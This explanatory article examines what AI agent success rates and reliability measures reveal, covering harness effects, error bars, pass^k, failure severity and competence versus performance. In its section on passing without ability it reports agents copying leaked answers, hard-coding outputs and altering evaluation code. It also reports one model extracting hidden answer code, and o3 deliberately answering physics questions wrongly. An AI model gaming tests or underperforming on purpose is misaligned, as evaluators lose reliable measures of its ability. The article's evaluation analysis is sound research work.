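# What task success rates can and cannot show about AI agents

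## What does a task success rate measure, and what does it leave open?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Most agents today combine a language model, which produces text, with software that turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or running a command. Developers and researchers usually judge an agent by its success rate, which is the share of a set of tasks that it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Benchmark scores shape decisions about which agents to release, fund and deploy, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

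A task success rate is easy to compute and compare, but it measures something narrower than most of the claims people base on it. This is easiest to see by following a single task from its instructions to its score.

### One repair, from instructions to mark

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. An evaluator could give an agent the code and a description of the fault, ask it to fix the fault, and withhold the tests that will check whether the fix works.

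The environment is everything that the agent can act on and that responds to it: here the program's files, the operating system and the installed tools. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. On each pass through the loop the harness shows the model what has happened so far. The model answers with some reasoning and a request, say to read the file that handles logins. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the full record of a run, its trajectory, as one sequence:

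τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ stands for the opening instructions, G for what the model generates at each of K steps, R for the environment's response, and ⊕ for "followed by".

When the agent stops, or runs out of time or budget, a procedure called the grader marks the run as a success or a failure. In the login example, the grader runs the hidden tests, which try to log in with an empty password and with no password at all, and the program has to refuse both. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 repair tasks from popular Python projects, works the same way. A repair counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass. The grader checks the program and ignores the agent's closing message, which is sensible because an agent can report a repair it never made.

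### What goes into the average

With N tasks and m runs of each, and with cᵢ successes on task i, the success rate is

(1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / m)

Evaluators often call this pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Many set m to 1 and report the share of tasks passed. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, environment, harness, grader, and time and money allowed per run. Changing any of these can change the success rate even when the model stays the same.

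A model's success rate can change substantially with the harness it runs in. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 repair tasks in two harnesses. It completed 63.5% of them in a minimal harness that the researchers had written themselves and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. The grader and the task descriptions also affect the rate. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. Among other problems, the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grader and the tasks, and a move to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because results depend on the harness as well as the model, both Anthropic and Bjarnason and colleagues define the agent under evaluation as the two together.

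The choice of tasks is harder to correct for, because no task set is the right one. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, one of the main developers of a widely used benchmark says that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. A score therefore partly reflects the developers' guess about what models will soon be able to do. A score of 30% on such a set does not mean that the agent fails at 70% of programming work.

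### How much of the number is luck

Say that an agent passes 80 of 100 repair tasks, with one run each. Another hundred tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion then applies:

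SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 72% to 88%. If a second agent passes 85 of a different 100 tasks, that isn't enough to show it is better, because the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 10.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and an 80% success rate on 500 tasks still has a margin of 3.5 points. It helps to give both agents the same tasks and compare them task by task, since the tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other.

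Some of this error comes from the tasks and some from the runs. Miller separates the two:

Var(estimated success rate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. E[σ²] is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. Running every task K times divides E[σ²] by K but doesn't change Var(x). In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. Related tasks add to the uncertainty, because ten repairs to one project provide less information than ten repairs to different projects. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

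Randomness alone can change an agent's success rate by several points between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread persisted when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text, to zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from this experiment, in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run therefore deserve some suspicion.

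More runs help with only a limited question, though. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval because it has to allow for which questions happened to end up in the benchmark. Even the wider interval applies only to similar questions, and the SWE-bench tasks were not drawn at random from all programming work. A margin of 7.8 points therefore accounts for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for how different a company's code may be from a popular Python project.

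### Adding difficulty to the score

A bare success rate also leaves out how hard the tasks were. Passing 80% of ten-minute repairs is a different achievement from passing 80% of repairs that take a week. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that puts difficulty into a familiar unit. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to human time t. In its simple form the curve is

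P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The 50% horizon is the time t at which a − b·log t equals zero, so log t = a/b. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and never complete others.

Time horizons are less exact than they sound. In December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI system hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both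 are tenfold gains. Time horizons make success rates easier to compare across years of very different models, but they are calculated from pass and fail marks, so they still depend on every choice of task, harness and grader behind those marks.

### The narrow black box and the wide one

Black-box evaluation means judging a system from its inputs and outputs, without examining its internal states. In the narrow version, the evaluator records only whether each attempt passed or failed. A hundred code repairs yield a hundred pass/fail results, which the success rate compresses into one number. In the wide version, the evaluator uses all visible behaviour: the trajectory, the repaired code, the cost, and what the agent does on a second attempt or after someone changes the task.

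Very different runs can earn the same mark. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent whose repair passes may have understood the fault, or may have found the finished patch in the project's version history. The grader passes both, but the trajectory would show the agent opening the history. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, now gives similar guidance. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep full logs.

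Still, there is a good reason to grade narrowly. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular steps would fail them. The same guide tells evaluators to read trajectories before they trust a score. These recommendations are compatible because the score establishes whether the program works, and the trajectory helps evaluators judge how much that score means.

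An evaluation that records a model's written reasoning still treats the model as a black box, because that reasoning is another output. It may or may not match the computation that selected the action, and examining that computation requires access to the model's internal states.

### Three inferences from a success rate

Most people who look at the results of 80 past repairs want to know what the agent can do, how it does it, and whether it will still do it next month on someone else's code. Answering any of these questions requires an inference beyond the data.

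A score records performance, what a system does on an occasion, and people use it to infer competence, the underlying ability. This inference can go wrong in both directions. The agent that copied the patch passed without repairing anything, and an agent can also pass by writing code that handles only the inputs it expects in the tests. These are shortcuts, ways of satisfying the grader without exercising the ability that the task was meant to test. A competent agent, on the other hand, fails if the tests require a particular error message that is not in the instructions, or if the harness lacks a tool that the job requires. Kirgis and colleagues discuss both problems as matters of internal validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The error margin calculated earlier does not account for these problems. If every task's version history contains the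 patch, running a thousand tasks will give a very precise estimate of how often the agent finds the patch, not of how often it can repair the code itself.

Even when an agent passes its tasks without cheating, its success rate does not show which mechanism produced the passes. An agent's mechanism is the internal process that turns what it observes into what it does. To fix a login fault, one agent might trace the password through the program, function by function, and work out where the check goes missing. Another might recognise a familiar kind of fault and apply the usual fix, with no representation of how this particular program works. If the fault is an ordinary one, both could write the same line of code. Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the data fit two or more explanations that disagree about cases not yet observed. More data of the same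 kind does not help, because both explanations predict it equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to test a case where the explanations predict different results, such as a program in which the usual fix is wrong, or examine the agent's internal process directly.

People stake the most money on the inference that an agent that succeeds on a test will also succeed under other conditions. Whether it does depends on its robustness, which is how well it maintains its success rate when the conditions of a task change. Rabanser and colleagues divide such changes into faults (a tool times out), changes in the environment that keep its meaning (a field has a new name), and rewordings of the instructions. They measure robustness by dividing the success rate after the change by the success rate before it, and cap the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% has a robustness of 0.75.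 The original 80% sets no lower limit on that ratio, because the agent may rely on some feature of the test environment that the next environment lacks, and the original score doesn't show whether it does.

An average success rate can hide a large difference between agents. In a made-up example, two agents each pass 80% of ordinary repair tasks, but when the functions in a program have been renamed, the first still passes 80% while the second passes 20%. On a benchmark without renamed functions, both have an expected score of 80%, however many tasks it contains. If 5% of the programs have renamed functions, the second agent's expected score is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. Random error in a 100-task test could easily hide that 3-point difference, even though the agents differ by 60 points on the programs with renamed functions.

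## What does an average over tasks hide about how an agent fails?

Two agents with the same success rate on the same tasks can fail in very different ways. One may fail the same few tasks every time, while the other fails a different few on each run. The average hides this difference. It also counts an unfinished job the same as one in which the agent deleted the customer's files.

### Two agents that score 80%

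Suppose agent A always completes the same eight of ten repair tasks and fails the other two, while agent B has a 0.8 chance of completing any of the ten on each attempt. Both have an expected success rate of 80%, and an evaluator who runs each task once can't tell them apart.

Repeated attempts can. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. If p is the agent's chance of completing a particular task, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

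pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The evaluator averages each task's success rate, p, over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues add a measure called outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if all attempts at each task end the same way and 0 if half the attempts at each task succeed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
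| pass@5 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |

Any other agent with an 80% success rate falls between A and B on all three measures, so an 80% average is compatible with any pass^5 from 0.33 to 0.80. Raising 80% to the fifth power gives the right pass^5 for B but far too low a figure for A. Even for a single task, this calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't.

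Which agent is more useful depends mostly on whether anyone can easily check the work. B is excellent for repairs that come with good tests, because its user can rerun it until the tests pass, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. Without such a check, B's near-perfect pass@5 is of little use, because the user gets one attempt, which is wrong one time in five, with no pattern to the errors. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. A is better for unsupervised work, provided someone has identified the tasks it fails and sends those to a person. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for business software, leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't want to retry.

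A high pass@k suggests that developers could improve an agent through training, which can make occasional successes more frequent. But according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the agent will do after training.

### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Outside a made-up example, nobody knows p. An evaluator has c successes in n runs of a task and can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

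pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, applies the formula to an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and gets a pass^8 estimate of 1/45, or 2.2%. It takes this estimate too literally when it treats it as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. If the agent's true chance of success is 0.8, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions, but its estimate is very rough for one task with barely more runs than k.

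Outcome consistency has a different problem, because a small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. About a third of the time B will complete a task five times out of five, and that task then looks perfectly consistent. If p̂ is the success rate over K runs, its variance is p(1 − p)/K, and the expected score for the task is

E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For B with five runs, this is 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. A still scores 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.64 to 0.51. Since 4p(1 − p) equals 1 − (2p − 1)², multiplying the measured consistency by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 removes the inflation on average.

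Rabanser and colleagues publish their current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they defend the uncorrected formula as a description of the observed runs rather than an estimate of hidden probabilities. This formula replaced one that scored every task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, a mistake that four readers pointed out. The newer formula is a fair way to rank agents with the same number of runs, but its scores shouldn't be treated as measures of long-run consistency.

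### Real agents lie between the extremes

The clearest evidence on actual agents comes from an experiment with 20 attempts per task. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks in which agents serve customers and staff of five fictional organisations. In one task, a traveller wants a quiet hotel room, and the agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, and the grader compares the final records with the required ones.

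GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate of the 12 models, 65.36%. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks and failed all 20 on 45, which it may never complete. On the remaining 334, about two thirds of the benchmark, it passed some attempts and failed others, so the outcome of any one attempt is partly luck. GPT-5.4 therefore resembles neither A nor B.

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6, came close to the made-up example. Their success rates were 37.91% and 37.66%, which most leaderboard readers would call a tie. Opus passed at least once on 70.02% of tasks and every time on 13.81% (70 tasks). Kimi passed at least once on 84.22%, or 72 more tasks than Opus, but every time on only 3.16% (16 tasks).

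Newer models show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by success rate (58.31%) but second by pass^20 (46.89%), just behind Claude Opus 5 (47.53%). Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20, 93.89%, but a pass^20 of 17.60%. The paper calculates pass^20 more leniently than Microsoft did earlier. It raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 passes in 20 attempts still counts for 0.36. GPT-5.2 passed every attempt on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total, but its pass^20 is 11.75%.

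The decline in pass^k as k grows can also show whether an agent reliably completes some of the tasks. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both complete 29% of tasks on a single attempt. GLM-5.2's score drops to 18% at k = 3 but only to 16% at k = 8, so it has a small set of tasks that it almost always completes. Kimi K3's score keeps falling and reaches zero to two decimal places.

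The gap between an agent's best run and its typical one is even wider on long research projects. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-level machine-learning papers, removed each paper's own method from its code, and asked a GPT-5 agent to invent something to beat the older methods that remained. The agent made three attempts at each project, and only one of the 15 beat the strongest older method on the project's main measure. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. But the one successful attempt, on explaining predictions about time series, also beat the original paper's solution, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. The agent's mean score on that project was 0.329.

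GPT-5 is an old model by now, and three attempts at five projects is a small experiment. But Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to find out why the agent fell short, which its average couldn't show. When they gave it a short description of the missing method, it still mostly failed to match the older methods. On one project, its written plan described the method correctly, but its code produced no artificial training data. More money and another 12 hours didn't help either. The main difficulty seems to have been carrying out an experiment rather than thinking of one. Occasional success may still be valuable in research, since a laboratory can test a proposed method and discard the failures.

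### Twelve measures of reliability

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in more than consistency. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other safety-critical systems, and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time, keeps working when conditions vary, gives warning of its failures, and limits the harm those failures cause. They turned these concerns into twelve measures, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

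| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in the share of each action type |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between the runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
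| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | For each: the capped after ÷ before ratio defined earlier |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 |
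| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, over tasks that had one |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle airline customers' requests, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations typical of real users. They also renamed fields, changed date formats, and caused faults such as time-outs in 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent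 how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was modest throughout. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

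In Princeton's current figures, averaged over the two benchmarks, two agents have nearly the same accuracy, 50.3% and 49.9%, but outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. The correction for five runs lowers these consistencies to about 0.44 and 0.59. High consistency is not necessarily good, however. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it fails so regularly.

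Agents handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more for robustness to faults, while their scores for rewordings range from 0.76 to 0.96. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) left the agent to deal with a fault. Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes to the environment cover a small part of what agents meet in use; changes that make an agent's whole strategy fail are a harder test.

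The results on confidence matter most to someone who has an agent like A and wants to know which tasks not to give it. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Recent models are much better calibrated, especially Claude models. But an agent that states 80% confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help anyone predict which tasks it will fail. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, with 0.5 equal to chance. On GAIA, it has stagnated or worsened. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, and the best score is only 0.75. On τ-bench, keeping only the tasks on which an agent stated the most confidence would have been no better than keeping tasks at random for most models.

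Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and other harnesses could give quite different profiles. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Running models at zero temperature may make them look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a success rate of 80% can have a margin of error of about 15 points, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

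Their overall reliability score has some of the same problem because it averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports a consistency of 0.61 for that model on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, but the tracker's single figure does not show this difference. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms keep the measures separate and set a minimum for each before testing begins.

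### How bad the failures are

None of the measures of repeated success reflects how serious a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. The agents could also have the same pass^k, but one occasionally misnames a folder, which takes seconds to fix, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that engineers needed hours to reconstruct.

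In 12.1% of failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench, the agent changed something but chose the wrong record, amount or policy. In 2.5%, it looked things up but never attempted the change. The grader marks both as failures. An unanswered request is annoying, but a refund to the wrong customer leaves the company worse off than if it had used no agent.

To keep frequency and severity apart, Rabanser and colleagues calculate how often an agent breaks a rule and, separately, how serious the violations are, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. Their combined safety score is

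safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

If two agents each break a rule on 4% of tasks, but one agent's violations are all minor and the other's are all serious, their safety scores are 0.99 and 0.96. The difference is small, even though nobody would treat the two agents alike, because the scale counts a deleted database as only four times as bad as a minor slip. The separate scores for compliance and harm are more informative. On the tracker, one agent with an accuracy of 79.0% scores 0.94 for compliance and 0.47 for harm, while another with an accuracy of 80.0% scores 0.99 and 0.88. However, when an agent rarely breaks rules, there are few cases from which to judge severity.

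Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Five runs per task are also far too few to show that a catastrophe is rare.

### Would a more capable agent make this unnecessary?

One could object that this concern is temporary. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state complete confidence each time, so better models might solve the problem without anyone measuring reliability separately.

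Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for an agent with 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents are far below that on realistic tasks. They also expect developers to keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owners can identify and guard against, while another with the same score may fail unpredictably.

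The objection has more support in their own data than this reply suggests. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable, partly because the reliability measures themselves depend on accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75, while one that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% gets 0.84, though neither can tell its successes from its failures. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, since an agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81. The order within the top six does differ, though, and the most accurate agent ranks third for reliability.

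How much accuracy is enough depends on how many times in a row the agent has to succeed. At 95% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.95. At 99%, it is between 0.95 and 0.99, a difference that would not matter for many purposes. But pass^20 can be as low as 0.82 at 99% accuracy, and a company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a day would notice. The company would also need to know what happens in the 1% of cases that fail, because even very high accuracy doesn't limit the damage from a single failure.

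## Does a pass show ability, and does a fail show its absence?

The calculations so far have taken every pass and fail at face value, but an agent can pass a task without the ability it is meant to test, or fail despite having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They argue that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first kind of error and overlook the second.

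### Passing without the ability

An agent can pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Kirgis and colleagues collected many such cases from published evaluations. Web-browsing agents meant to research their answers found the benchmark's dataset on a public site, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges whose goal is to obtain a secret string, some agents found the strings in online write-ups. On programming benchmarks, some submitted hard-coded outputs. Agents have also changed the evaluation code so that it reports success regardless of what they did.

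A model may also have seen the answer in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions appear in training data. A remembered answer is harder to detect than one copied during the test, because the only sign in the trajectory may be an unusually direct repair.

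Kirgis and colleagues accept that finding a leaked answer takes some ability, possibly an important one, though not the one the benchmark is meant to test.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put code in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating runs.

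| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ because nobody knows what the model would have done without the shortcuts. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed all of those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have completed them all. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a horizon of this length. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its best competitors, based on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. METR also believes that how often a model cheats depends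 partly on how the evaluation words its prompts and tasks.

### Repairs that pass the tests but not the review

A pass can also mislead when nobody has cheated. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The repairs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from three of its 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 repairs written by five models and 47 human repairs that the projects had originally accepted. Nobody told them which were which.

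The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, so some rejections reflect taste or unusual strictness. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even then, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests.

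Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the reported fault or broke other code, so the grader was wrong to pass them. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. An agent that writes untidy but working code has shown that it can fix the fault, and its score is misleading only if read as the share of repairs that are ready to use.

Whitfill and colleagues don't conclude that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old, and later models may do better.

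The study also had maintainers review 31 repairs, across 27 tasks, that had failed the automated tests. In this small sample, they found only one task for which the grader had rejected a valid repair.

### Failing despite the ability

Graders aren't always accurate. OpenAI warns that the tests in open-source projects can be too strict for a benchmark, because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. Kirgis and colleagues describe a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Answer keys also go out of date. On a popular web benchmark, more than half of the tasks changed in some way within a year.

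The harness often causes the failure. In many evaluations, tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks. Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved results on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. The harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. In one evaluation, the benchmark instructed the agent to abstain, while the harness encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

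Limits on time and computation cut off agents that would have succeeded later. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which each tenfold increase in the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, raised performance by the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. A low limit would have made the agents look less able than they were.

Models can also fail because they don't attempt the task properly, and a grader marks these as ordinary failures. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had underestimated models' hacking ability because some refused the task and others stopped working on it without explanation. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing well would count against it.

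### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the agent's efficiency with that of human players, so it is not a plain success rate.

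The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 against $26,100. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

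OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest a similar effect.

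The 62.7% score isn't a mistake, though. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, treats every developer's model alike, and lets the model decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well the model plays with the memory system its developer designed for it. Astra's failures in the Standard harness are therefore weak evidence that it can't work out the rules of a new game, and much better evidence about how well it chooses what to remember.

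The scores are still easy to misuse. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published the comparison too.

### Which failures count against competence?

Linguists have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. Chomsky (1965) described linguistic theory as the study of an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction, limited memory or slips of the tongue. Competence is that speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is how real people use it. When someone gets lost in a long nested sentence, linguists attribute the failure to limited working memory rather than ignorance of the grammar.

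People could easily use this distinction to excuse any failure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists guard against this. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only be because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows, which they could watch without using their hands. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they did know something about gravity.

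Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious obstacle, this failure was much stronger evidence that he lacked the ability to learn grammar than a failure to speak would have been.

Firestone likewise recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each when comparing the two. In a case Millière and Rathkopf describe, people had outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

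Millière and Rathkopf define competence without any reference to human knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They call the things that get in the way auxiliary factors, and distinguish three kinds:

- The test may demand something unrelated to the ability. A model can do worse when someone asks it which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences.
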